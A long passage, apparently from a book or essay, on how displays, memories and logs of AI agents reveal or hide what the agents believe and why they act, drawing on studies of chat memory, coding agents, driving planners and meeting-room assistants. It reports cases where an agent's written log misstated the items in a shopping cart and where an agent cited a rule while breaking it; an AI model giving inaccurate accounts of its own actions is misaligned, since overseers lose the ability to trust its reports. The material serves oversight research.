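Mr. Jones's 87 percent for the merger meeting is a live belief, which the agent recalculates whenever people move or speak. The same screen shows the inputs behind it. A stored belief, which the agent writes down for later use, can outlast its inputs. A later display may then show the belief's consequences without anything that would expose a mistake.

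Suppose the newer assistant, which keeps notes between meetings, is listening on Monday when Mishal says "we shouldn't rule out manufacturers". The speech recogniser turns "shouldn't" into "should". Jeff could catch the error in the transcript, but he is looking at Mishal. The assistant saves the note "The team has ruled out manufacturers." On Thursday it draws up a table of companies that leaves out Kawasaki Motors. Thursday's camera pictures, names, transcript and task are all correct, so the missing row is the only sign of the error.

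New evidence can lower confidence in a mistaken live belief, as when further conversation makes a tour less likely. Nothing on Thursday tests the note in this way. If Mishal and Jeff choose from the software companies in the table, the assistant may save a second note, "The team prefers software companies", based on their actual choices. Deleting the first note would then leave the second in place.

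### Minutes of what the agent believed

Mr. Jones generates minutes automatically by sampling its belief display, so the beliefs it shows during a meeting are also stored. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest using these minutes as an alternative to written ones and to draw conclusions from a set of similar meetings, but they describe them as a summary of the agent's belief about the proceedings.

Someone who missed the meeting will probably read the minutes as a record of what happened. If one sample is taken just after Mishal and Jeff stop at the demonstration wall, it shows a tour at 89 percent. The next might show a merger meeting at 87 percent, and the reader would conclude that the meeting began with a tour. Combining many meetings would not average out this error. If the two always stop at the wall first, the laboratory could count dozens of tours that never took place.

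Sampling can also miss the belief that mattered most. A task's probability might stay above the threshold for a few seconds, long enough for the agent to change the wall screen, and then drop below it before the next sample.

If an agent's minutes record a tour that never happened, they can still show accurately what the agent believed, which is what a developer needs. A correction should therefore sit beside the original entry instead of replacing it, so that a colleague who missed the meeting can read that there was no tour and the developer can still see the agent's mistake.

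### What current agents store and what users see

Some agents keep their memory in readable notes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, a coding agent, starts every conversation by loading instructions that the user wrote and notes that the agent wrote from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced a similar arrangement for its chat assistant in August 2026. The assistant adds to short topic files during a conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each file.

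Other agents show a summary of what they store. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the memory summary may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it. ChatGPT can also list the sources it used to personalise a response, such as a past chat or an email, but this list may be incomplete too.

The least readable record an agent keeps is a compressed history. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, which is called compaction. In one service for developers, OpenAI returns this version encrypted and describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A display could show that compaction took place, but not what information was kept.

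Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, measured how much of the stored information users can see. They invented people with 83 personal details each and mentioned the details in conversations with five commercial agents, without asking the agents to remember them. They then looked at the memory settings, asked the agents about each detail, deleted everything and asked again.

| Agent | Details visible in settings | Details that specific questions revealed | Specific questions that revealed a detail after deletion |
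|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 0% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the settings did. The last column counts questions instead of details, so it can't be subtracted from the one before. Lucky guesses could explain a figure as low as Claude's, but ChatGPT's is too high for that, particularly since the researchers chose unusual details. The tests ran in June and July 2026, before Claude's memory changed.

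Asking an agent what it remembers cannot replace a display of its memory. When asked a general question about what they remembered, Claude gave only 6 percent of the details and ChatGPT gave 31.3 percent. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, asked agents with five memory systems what they had stored on particular topics. The answers scored between 65.9 and 84 percent for completeness and accuracy.

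### MemoSync

A complete list of memories may be of little use if nobody reads it. In *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 12 developers went through their own coding agents' conversation logs and memories with a researcher. One opened his agent's memory and found more than a thousand lines, many about the details of past runs. None of the 12 maintained the memory continuously, and ten usually checked it only after something had gone wrong. Nine could see the stored items but not which ones the agent had selected for the current request. Seven had tried asking the agent to repeat what it remembered, but this only gave them another output to check.

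Before the agent starts on a request, MemoSync has the developer review proposed new memories, memories from other projects that might apply, and entries that look outdated or contradictory. Each item applies to the person, the project or the session. The developer then sees which items the agent will receive and how it expects to use them, and can add or remove items.

While the agent works, it cites the items it is using. In the paper's example, a developer is adding a payment system to an online shop. The agent cites a rule that the server must recalculate order totals, but reports that it is reading the total from the customer's request. The developer notices the conflict, stops the run and corrects the error.

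Afterwards, a language model checks the whole exchange in a separate branch of the conversation and labels each item by whether it was violated, shaped the work, did not apply or had no visible effect. The display shows whether a label comes from this check or from the agent's own citations. This matters because an agent can cite a rule while breaking it, though the check is also a language model's judgement.

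Zhang and colleagues compared MemoSync with two common arrangements. In one, the agent updated its memory automatically and participants could read a summary or ask for changes. In the other, participants and the agent shared a text file that either could edit. Each of the 132 participants (44 per group) built parts of two rental websites over four sessions with the same coding agent.

| Measure | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
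|---|---|---|---|
| Stored content matched what the participant wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Participant judged correctly what the agent had stored | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Score for the finished websites | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Times the participant inspected the memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

All of MemoSync's leads in the table were statistically significant, but its lead over automatic memory was not significant on a stricter measure that also required each item to apply in the right place. Participants did not report a higher workload despite the extra inspection. Users of the shared file could see and edit all of it, but they knew the least about what the agent had stored, probably because they lost track of the file as it grew.

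The first two measures are weaker than they look. Both come from ratings of the same displayed items, all of which were in memory, so the top rating was always the correct answer about what the agent had stored. A participant who gave every item the top rating would score 100 percent on both measures. People who have just approved an item may also be more inclined to say they wanted it.

The website scores don't depend on these ratings, but MemoSync was already ahead in the first session, when there was little to remember. Better extraction and selection of memories could explain some of that lead without any help from the person. Testing a version of MemoSync that accepted its own proposals would have helped separate this effect from that of the person's help. The study also didn't measure how often people caught a false memory, such as the note about manufacturers.

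Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One left the agent working while he wrote a paper. When he returned, the check had flagged a rule the agent hadn't followed, which he said he would have missed before. Several wanted fewer confirmations, for example when they had already stated a preference clearly.

### Reviewing a summary before the agent saves it

The best time to check the note about manufacturers is probably at the end of Monday's meeting, when Mishal still remembers what she said and the transcript is available. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes software that adds a browser interface to agents that normally run in a text terminal. It applies the same idea to compaction by displaying the summary of a long session so that the user can edit it before the agent saves it. A panel also lists the memory files, and the user can load or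 unload each one with a click.

A reviewer can correct a false sentence in the summary fairly easily, but an omission is harder because she has to remember what was left out. Zhuang and colleagues note that automatic summaries often omit content that users need, so showing the summary beside the conversation would help more than showing it alone. Their paper is a demonstration with three worked examples, none of which tests the review of summaries.

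### Should the law require editable memory?

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and proposes six interface features that regulators could require, including memory that users can inspect and edit. An agent may hold private information about its user, as well as wrong inferences that only the user can recognise. Several countries already require marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button, which forces senders to build a working way to unsubscribe. Feng and colleagues expect rules about agents' interfaces to force similar changes in the underlying systems.

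A company could comply with such a rule and still hide the controls deep in a settings menu. Feng and colleagues suggest regulating the number of clicks it takes to reach them. The number of clicks is easy to check, but limiting it would not have helped the developers who had access to a memory file and didn't read it.

A rule about visible memory also doesn't cover inferences that never appear in it. Jarin and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose all information about a user that can influence the agent's later behaviour. This is the right target, but it is hard to enforce from outside because an auditor can find a hidden detail only by thinking to ask about it. The display should also distinguish what the user said from what the system concluded, as *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends for companion agents. For example, "Mishal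 said to rule out manufacturers" needs a different correction from "Mishal seems uninterested in manufacturers".

The hardest problem is that editing an entry may not change the data derived from it. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from, related files and the entry in the summary, and disconnect any app that contains the fact. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that a fact can also survive in later messages where the model refers to it only indirectly.

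Goel and colleagues tested what happens when users ask an agent to forget or change something. The best of the five memory systems deleted 47 percent of the facts it was asked to forget, but it only hides deleted memories from searches and keeps the originals in a log. No system made more than 3.66 percent of the requested edits. These results partly reflect missing features, because some systems, as the researchers set them up, had no way to act on such requests.

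Feng and colleagues advise regulators to start where companies have the least reason to act on their own. Companies have a reason to show some memory, because people rate chatbots more highly when they can see what the chatbot remembers, according to research cited in *What should AI forget?* (2026). They have less reason to show all of it or to trace every copy of a deleted fact, so a legal duty would probably make the most difference there. *What should AI forget?* also objects that visible memory leaves users to find and fix unwanted entries one at a time, and proposes deciding in advance what an agent should not keep.

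### The other people in the room

Only account holders have these controls. A job candidate who walks into Mr. Jones's room can't use them, yet anyone facing the screen can see her face in the camera snapshots and her words in the speech cloud. If the agent keeps these inputs so that an auditor can check its beliefs later, it also keeps a record of her visit. And if the agent mistakes Jeff for Ana, its log will show Ana at a confidential meeting she never attended.

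The conflict is inherent in the layered display because the inputs that reveal people's private information also reveal the agent's errors. There are three obvious ways to reduce it, each with a different drawback.

*Redaction* removes sensitive content before anyone sees it, or before the agent stores it. If the faces in Mr. Jones's snapshots were blurred, a user could still notice two people talking into a dead microphone, but she could no longer see that the person labelled Ana is Jeff. Feng and colleagues describe computer-using agents that stop taking screenshots on sensitive pages, such as banking sites, and ask the user to watch instead. Skipping the screenshot protects more than blurring a stored one, but it leaves a gap in the record and depends on the software recognising what is sensitive.

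*Access by role* keeps the inputs but limits who can open them. The wall might show only the task and the names, while a developer could open the camera frames and an auditor the full log. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disabled people who use conversational AI, wanted this kind of control and would let ChatGPT remember everything as long as nobody else could get into the account. The arrangement is less attractive for the candidate, because it doesn't reduce what the room collects and it hides the evidence from the people best placed to notice that Jeff is not Ana.

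Access rules also have to cover the agent itself, which can reveal a memory during a task. In a test by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini included 71 percent of the stored personal details at least once in emails to an outside recipient. Goel and colleagues added a filter that released sensitive memories only when a task clearly needed them. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 57.6 to 31.8 percent, while the share of helpful answers fell only from 74.9 to 70.1 percent.

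*Short retention* leaves the live display intact and deletes the inputs soon afterwards. It suits faults that people notice during the meeting. But if the room deletes Monday's audio on Tuesday and keeps the mistaken note about manufacturers, nobody can check the note against the recording. The note should expire too, or somebody should confirm it while the audio still exists. A month later, an auditor would find at most a hash of the recording, which can verify a copy but can't recreate one.

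For an ordinary meeting room, the best compromise is probably to show the inputs live, delete them and any unconfirmed notes within days, and let anyone who was present ask to have them kept longer if they dispute what happened. Deletion within days would be too soon for systems whose failures come to light slowly.

### Legal duties to keep records

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists what investigators need to reconstruct an agent's decisions, including tamper-evident logs, a record of its tool use and documented changes to its memory, but the law so far requires much less.

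Vehicle regulations already require some records of this kind. United Nations Regulation No. 156, which the European Union applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to identify the software versions that affect a vehicle's approval and to document updates. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to record events such as when the system is switched on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. An investigator can therefore establish which software was running and whether it was in control. Neither regulation requires a record of how the car interpreted the scene.

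The EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. They must log events automatically, and their providers and users generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Delays in writing the technical standards were one reason for the postponement.

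By contrast, the EU's data protection law, which already applies, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Most meeting assistants would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, but one that recognises people from across the room by comparing their faces with staff photographs might, because the Act's high-risk list includes remote biometric identification. The logs of those systems must include the input data that led to each match, so the operator may have to keep camera frames that a short retention period would delete.

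## Whether the display shows what drives the agent

Even a complete log of an agent's beliefs is of limited use if the agent acted on something else. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes two puzzling stops from road tests by MIT researchers and Motional, a self-driving car company. In one test, the car detected a cyclist and stopped. A display of what the experimental planner was responding to showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and later analysis showed that a backup safety system had applied the brakes. In the other test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. According to the display, the planner was reacting to a nonexistent stopped vehicle ahead.

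A display is *accurate* if its content matches the world. It is *faithful* if its content matches the internal states and inputs that determine the agent's behaviour. The stopped vehicle on Motional's display was inaccurate, because it did not exist, but faithful, because it was the reason the car stopped. If the dashboard had shown an ordinary picture of the cyclist, the picture would have been accurate but unfaithful to the planner, though it might still have been faithful to the car as a whole, since the backup system presumably did respond to the cyclist. Anyone who calls a display faithful therefore has to say which part of the system they mean. The difference mattered to the safety driver, who became more careful around the cyclist after seeing the display.

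Someone who wants to know whether Jeff is in the meeting room needs an accurate display, but explaining why Mr. Jones put up the tour slides requires a faithful one, which has to include the agent's false beliefs.

### Testing a display by changing what it shows

The direct test of faithfulness is to change a displayed state, or whatever caused it, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the display would lead one to expect. Mr. Jones's screen implies that the agent put up the acquisitions table because its confidence that this was a merger meeting had reached 87 percent. A developer could test this by replaying the meeting and changing that number to 10 percent just before the agent compares it with the threshold. If the table still appears, something other than that number caused the agent to show it.

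Removing the traffic cone tested the effect of a physical object. Anyone can run such a test without access to the software, but it proves less than a test that changes the software's internal state. Suppose a car's screen and brakes both respond to the camera image and have no other connection. When a pedestrian leaves the road, her picture disappears from the screen and the car speeds up, just as would happen if the brakes depended on the detection behind the picture. To tell the two designs apart, a developer has to change the detection while keeping the camera image the same.

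Almost any change disturbs a complex system a little, so the test also needs a control, which is a similar change that keeps the meaning the same.

Displays take their content from four kinds of source. From most to least closely connected with behaviour, these are variables that the controller reads, side outputs of the agent's network, read-outs trained on that network's internal activations, and text that the agent writes about itself.

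### Variables the controller reads

Mr. Jones's task probability belongs to the first kind, because the agent compares that number with a threshold before it acts. A display that reads the same stored number can have only small errors. For example, the agent's modules run asynchronously, so the number on the wall might be slightly older than the one that triggered an action.

However, a controller can read a variable and give it hardly any weight. Some driving planners first turn camera images into a list of detected road users and map features, then plan a path from that list. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, measure how much such a planner relies on each entry by removing the entry and planning again:

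rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f₋ᵢ(Q, e)‖

Here Q is the list, e is the car's own motion and f is the planner. In f₋ᵢ, a neutral placeholder replaces object i. The reliance rᵢ is the distance between the two planned paths. Guo and colleagues then use the object's type, its distance from the car's path and the time to a possible collision to estimate whether it could physically affect the car. If the planner relies heavily on an object that could not affect the car, they classify the reliance as spurious.

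They applied this to SparseDrive, a planner that others had trained, on recorded city driving. Objects that could affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence as objects that could not. In some frames, though, the most influential irrelevant object shifted the path as much as a relevant one did. Viewers could see this if the screen shaded each detected object by its rᵢ instead of drawing them all in the same style.

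The usual accuracy scores would not show it either, because suppressing the irrelevant objects changed those scores by less than 0.1 metres. But the geometric estimate relies on the detector's measurements of position and speed, which may be wrong, and it could classify a parked ice-cream van as irrelevant when a careful driver would slow down for it.

A commercial robotaxi's controller uses more than a list of objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines camera, laser and radar data and produces both a list of objects and *embeddings*, which are learned strings of numbers without human labels. A decoder uses both to generate the car's path. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argues that nobody can list a set of variables that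 is sufficient for driving well. If that is right, a display of the objects will always leave out some of what determines how the car drives.

Waymo also uses the objects to check the path after the decoder produces it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. A detected pedestrian can therefore affect the car through the decoder or through this check. Waymo doesn't say in either post whether the rider's screen shows these same objects.

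### Side outputs: the case of openpilot

A *side output* is something a network produces alongside its decision but doesn't use to make that decision. The clearest documented example is openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes its driving policy as two networks. The first turns camera images into *features*, an internal numerical summary of the scene. The developers train it to predict lane lines, road edges, the car in front and the path a human driver would take, then freeze it. The second network reads the last two seconds of features, predicts the same things again, and also outputs the next action as a steering curvature and an acceleration.

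The second network takes the features as input, but not the lane lines. Goff and colleagues state that the software uses the lane lines and road edges for visualisation and never for steering. If a developer deleted the lines from the output, the screen would change but the car would steer the same way.

The detected car ahead, however, can affect the vehicle's speed. In the release described in *openpilot 0.10*, Chill mode still controlled speed with a conventional rule based on that car, while Experimental mode left speed to the network. Deleting the car from the output in Chill mode could therefore make the vehicle accelerate. The developers worked on detecting stopped cars because Chill mode relied on this detection. The notes for the next version, *openpilot 0.11*, describe the detected objects and lines as being for visualisation only, apart from a fallback that uses the car ahead.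 Items on the same screen can thus be connected to the controls in entirely different ways, and a driver cannot see the difference.

A side output is evidence about the features it shares with the driving decision. If mud on the camera ruined those features, both the lane lines and the steering would probably go wrong. But the connection can be weak. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports that TransFuser, a research planner, scored 83.6 on a driving measure when its training included detecting road users and mapping the scene from above, and 82.6 when it didn't. The planner could evidently drive almost as well without learning to produce anything a screen could draw. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites a similar result for another planner, PARA-Drive, whose developers could remove some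 perception modules without making the driving worse.

Suppose a passenger in a car of this design sees a pedestrian drawn at the kerb. She can conclude that the features contained enough information to draw the pedestrian. Since the path comes from the same features, the car is more likely to take the pedestrian into account, but it may not. Similarly, a missing pedestrian does not prove that the car will fail to brake. Passengers may well assume anyway that the car will respond to pedestrians on the display and fail to brake for any that are missing.

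The planned path would be better evidence, because the passenger could see whether it stops short of the pedestrian. But the designer would have to draw it from the right output. In openpilot, the second network's predicted path is separate from the curvature and acceleration that it passes on as the next action, so a faithful drawing would have to use the curvature and acceleration. In a car with a safety check like Waymo's, the drawing would also have to show when the check had rejected a path.

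The public cannot tell which design many cars use. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of Tesla's owner's manual, the screen shows the road and detected objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes a single network trained all the way from sensors to controls. Neither description establishes whether the car uses the drawn objects to decide how to drive. The term "end-to-end" doesn't establish this either, because it refers to how developers train a network and leaves open how they divide it into parts, as Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out in a quote published by Understanding AI.

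A side output can also affect the agent's later actions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) presents robot skills that generate a movement together with a prediction of its result, such as the robot holding a book. The prediction does not control that movement, but a planner uses such predictions to monitor progress and choose the next skill, so a wrong prediction can change what the robot does a few seconds later.

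### Read-outs of internal activations

Sometimes a network has no output for the thing people want to see. A developer can then train a small extra model, often called a *probe*, to estimate it from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Suppose a company wants a dashboard that shows whether its chatbot is treating the user as a beginner. A developer would record the activations h during many conversations with known beginners and experts, then fit weights w and a constant c so that

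p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

is close to 1 for beginners and close to 0 for experts. The dashboard displays p.

A probe that is right 95 percent of the time shows that the activations contain information about the user, but not that the chatbot uses it. The activations might encode that a user writes short, simple questions, which is enough for the probe to classify the user, even if the chatbot gives everyone the same answers. The dashboard would then describe the user correctly but misrepresent what drives the chatbot's answers.

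The test is to move the activations in the direction w, which raises the displayed p, and see whether the answers become simpler. If they do, the direction affects the chatbot's behaviour. The direction's name may still be wrong. Beginners may also write less formally, so the change could have made the chatbot treat the user as informal rather than as a beginner.

The Concept-Wrapper Network behind Motional's display avoids the first problem by changing the controller. It translates the activations of a driving network into concepts such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" and "Close to Cyclist". The final decision stage can act only on those concepts, so they are inputs to the decision and not just a read-out. Tomov reports that this changed driving performance by less than 1 percent in a comparison with leading algorithms. Such a small change is encouraging, because forcing decisions through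 a few named concepts could easily have discarded information the planner needed.

Tomov works at Motional, and the stops at the cone and the cyclist are individual cases from an early planner with known gaps, so they don't show how often the display is right. The names may still be a weakness here too, because a concept labelled "Close to Cyclist" might also respond to a pushchair or a narrow lane, and the display would show the same label.

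### Text the agent writes about itself

Text is the easiest source to read, but it has the loosest connection with behaviour. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a web agent's written log beside its live browser. The task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, according to which the cart had three items, although the cart in the browser had only two.

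The log was inaccurate, but the incident doesn't show whether it was unfaithful. The agent may have wrongly registered three successful additions and acted on that, in which case the log faithfully reported a false belief. Or one click may have visibly failed, and the agent based its summary on what it had meant to do. A developer could test this by removing another item from the cart and letting the agent continue. If the log still gave three, its count would not be coming from the cart. In either case, the participant could catch the error by comparing the log with the cart, which was already on the screen. A display could make this easier by showing the shop's own item count next to the agent's.

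Zhang and colleagues, who built HANSEL, describe a similar risk for shopping agents. A user may read in a summary that a product meets every requirement, even though the agent never applied the right filters and missed a better option.

Written reasoning comes before the action, so it might guide the action rather than just summarize it. Researchers have tested this on language models in two main ways. They edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or they change a cue in the question and check whether the reasoning reflects it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) adapts both tests to four driving models that write a justification and then output a path. Driving suits these tests because a path can change by a few centimetres, while a multiple-choice answer either changes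 or doesn't.

For the first test, they kept the camera images the same, edited the model's text and had the model produce a new path. They measured the average distance between this path and the original one. As a control, they subtracted the distance that paraphrasing the text caused. They also blanked the cameras to find out how much each model's path could change. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. ORION's figures come from 799 scenes in one data set, and the others from 349 driving events in another.

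| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with meaningless filler | Decision rewritten, such as left to right | Decision negated with a template | Decision taken from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to having its meaning changed. For ORION, an instruction to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to the content, though the largest effect was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

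That yardstick is harsh, because a car without cameras has lost nearly everything it needs. A small response to a false sentence can also be sensible, since a good driver should ignore text that says to move left when the image shows a truck there. The results are still evidence against the text being the cause of the path, because replacing the stated reason with its opposite changed the driving little.

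Text that has little effect on the path could still describe it correctly. Manalu and colleagues tested this by checking which side the path ended on in unedited cases where the text specified left or right. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 cases on one data set and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, neither better than chance.

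AutoVLA's path therefore depended little on its text, but the text still predicted well where the car would go, probably because both follow the navigation instruction the model receives. The comparison may be unfair to the Alpamayo models, whose text often describes a small nudge around an obstacle. On a bend, the curve of the road could easily hide a nudge, whereas AutoVLA's typical left and right paths ended about seven metres apart.

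For the second test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. They did this for 104 to 164 objects in each of three models. The new text consistently left out the erased object, which is good evidence that the models' descriptions depend on what is in the image. The path did not always change when the text did. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed about the same. The paper gives no count of such cases.

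*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by comparing driving models trained with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning barely changed their planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. Manalu and colleagues point out that this comparison shows that training a model to write reasoning hardly improves its planning, but doesn't show whether the path a particular model plans depends on the reasoning it has just written.

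In some designs, the displayed text cannot affect what the agent does. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes systems that produce text and a path from the same visual features, with no connection from the text to the path. Manalu and colleagues had to exclude one such model, OmniDrive, because editing its text could not have affected its driving. A passenger should treat such text as a side output, like openpilot's lane lines.

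### Limits of the intervention test

A displayed state may matter even when changing it has no effect. Suppose two pedestrians cross side by side. If either one is removed, the car still brakes for the other, so rᵢ is zero for both, although together they are the whole reason for the stop. A developer can remove them as a pair, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly, and a scene with 20 objects has more than a million. Backup systems cause the same difficulty. Motional's car would still have braked if the cyclist had been deleted from the planner's input.

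When a change has an effect, the agent may be reacting to the strangeness of the edit. No real scene contains the neutral placeholder that Guo and colleagues put in the list, and AutoVLA was probably never trained on a justification made of full stops. Editing an image can also leave traces. Manalu and colleagues had people rate three tools for erasing objects and chose the one that also removed shadows and reflections. They then discarded scenes with visible remnants, such as the red glow from an erased car's tail lights.

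The test covers only the situations someone tries. A concept that controls braking on a dry road in Las Vegas might not affect it in snow. The test also covers only what is on the display. Mr. Jones's 87 percent could pass every test while a forgotten rule in the software also opened the acquisitions table at ten o'clock each Monday. To find that rule, a developer would have to notice the table opening when the percentage was low.

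Most users can't run the stronger version of the test because they can't access the agent's internal state. A passenger who wants to know whether the pedestrian shown on the screen affects the braking has to rely on the developer to publish the answer, as comma.ai did for its lane lines.

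## Who or what caused an event

When a screen changes or a light goes out in Mr. Jones's room, people may not know what caused it, whereas a passenger who asks why a car braked at least knows that the car did it. In the longer version of their paper on the display, Chakraborti and colleagues write that users "may find it difficult to attribute specific events and outcomes to the agent" because the agent is part of the environment as a whole. They leave out the "may" in the short conference version. They cite no study for the claim in either version, but there are good reasons to believe it.

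*Event attribution* means deciding whether an agent, a person, another system or chance caused an event. This is hard partly because the agent has no body to watch. People can see a robot's arm press a light switch, but they cannot see Mr. Jones send a command over the network. It is also hard because the agent shares its actuators. A light may respond to a wall switch, a motion sensor, the building's timer and the agent, and it looks the same whichever of them turned it off.

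Delays make it harder to tell what caused an event. Mr. Jones's modules run asynchronously, so the acquisitions table might appear ten seconds after the sentence that prompted it, when Jeff is already talking about lunch. An agent that learns can take days to act on something. People sometimes need to know why an agent did nothing, but if it decided not to interrupt or missed something it should have reported, they have no event to trace back.

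### Three questions about one event

"Did the agent cause this?" can be read as at least three questions, whose answers can differ: did the agent do it, would it have happened without the agent, and who is responsible?

Suppose Jeff leaves the meeting room at six and the agent turns off the light because it has concluded that the room is empty. The agent caused the light to go out at six, but the building's timer would have turned it off a minute later anyway. If Ana was still sitting in a corner that no camera covers, the agent left her in the dark a minute earlier than the timer would have, and the person responsible may be whoever positioned the cameras.

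Suppose Mishal books a room for Thursday at ten. The agent has heard her agree to the meeting, so it books the same room, and the calendar accepts both bookings. Without the agent's booking, the room would still have been taken, but it would not have been double-booked. The double booking would not have happened without Mishal's booking either. Asking what would have happened without each booking therefore shows that both were causes, but not how to divide the blame. To divide it, someone has to know who booked second, whether the agent could see the first booking, and whether anyone had told Mishal that the agent books rooms.

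In the third case, the projector overheats and the agent, which should have raised an alarm, stays silent. Taking the agent out of an otherwise identical room would not have saved the projector, so the useful comparison is with an agent that did its job. That comparison requires knowing what the agent was supposed to do, which has to be found in a specification or a promise rather than a log. But if the company removed an ordinary heat alarm when it installed the agent, never buying the agent would have saved the projector.

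### The argument for showing raw inputs

Chakraborti and colleagues offer the raw-input layer as a remedy. Their argument has four steps:

1. Mr. Jones is part of the environment and has no single body.
2. People therefore find it difficult to tell which events it caused.
3. The raw inputs show what information the agent is working with.
4. Showing them is therefore especially useful for an agent of this kind.

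The last step assumes that knowing what an agent received helps people tell what it caused, which the papers don't state. This is partly true. If the microphone was dead, the agent did not put up the table because of something Jeff had just said. The camera pictures may also show a different cause. A frame with Jeff's hand on the wall switch is good evidence that he turned off the light, though any security camera would have provided it too.

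But suppose the frame shows Jeff walking out with his hands in his pockets. The agent, the motion sensor or the timer could still have caused the event, and the agent would have received that frame whether or not it sent a command. Inputs show what the agent could have known, and the rest of the screen shows what it believes people are doing, so neither shows what the agent did.

An *action record* lists every command the agent sent, with the time, device and result, so it shows whether the agent did something. A complete record with no relevant command rules out the agent but doesn't identify the real cause. The same list should therefore include actions by the room's timers, wall switches and remote users. It should also include the agent's decisions not to act, such as "projector at 80 degrees, alarm set for 90, no alarm". Otherwise nobody can tell whether no alarm went off because the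 threshold was wrong or because the sensor was broken.

A *mark on each effect* puts the same information where people notice the event. The acquisitions table could show "Added by Mr. Jones at 10:42" in its corner. For a light, a small indicator beside the switch could show which system last changed it.

To find out what would have happened without the agent's command, software can rerun the evening with the timer and the other rules in place. In that rerun, the light goes out at one minute past six. This method works for devices that follow known rules, but it can't show what Mishal would have decided if the table had never appeared.

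All of this still does not settle who is responsible, but a record of who set each rule and who knew about it would help.

### Five questions for designers of sensing systems

Long before Mr. Jones, Bellotti, Back and colleagues described part of this problem in *Making Sense of Sensing Systems* (2002), which asked what happens when computers respond to speech, gestures or location instead of a keyboard and mouse. On an ordinary computer, a flashing cursor shows that the machine is ready and where typed text will go. Designers of sensing systems have no such conventions, so they have to answer five questions from scratch. The last column applies the questions to Mr. Jones.

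| Name | The user's question | In Mr. Jones's room |
|---|---|---|
| Address | How do I direct something to the system, or avoid doing so? | Talking to a colleague is enough to address it |
| Attention | How do I know whether it is attending to me? | It attends to everyone present, all the time |
| Action | How do I tell it what to do, and to what? | It infers this from the conversation |
| Alignment | How do I know it is doing the right thing? | The table on the wall may be its response or a colleague's shared screen |
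| Accident | How do I avoid or undo mistakes? | Undoing a change requires knowing which system made it |

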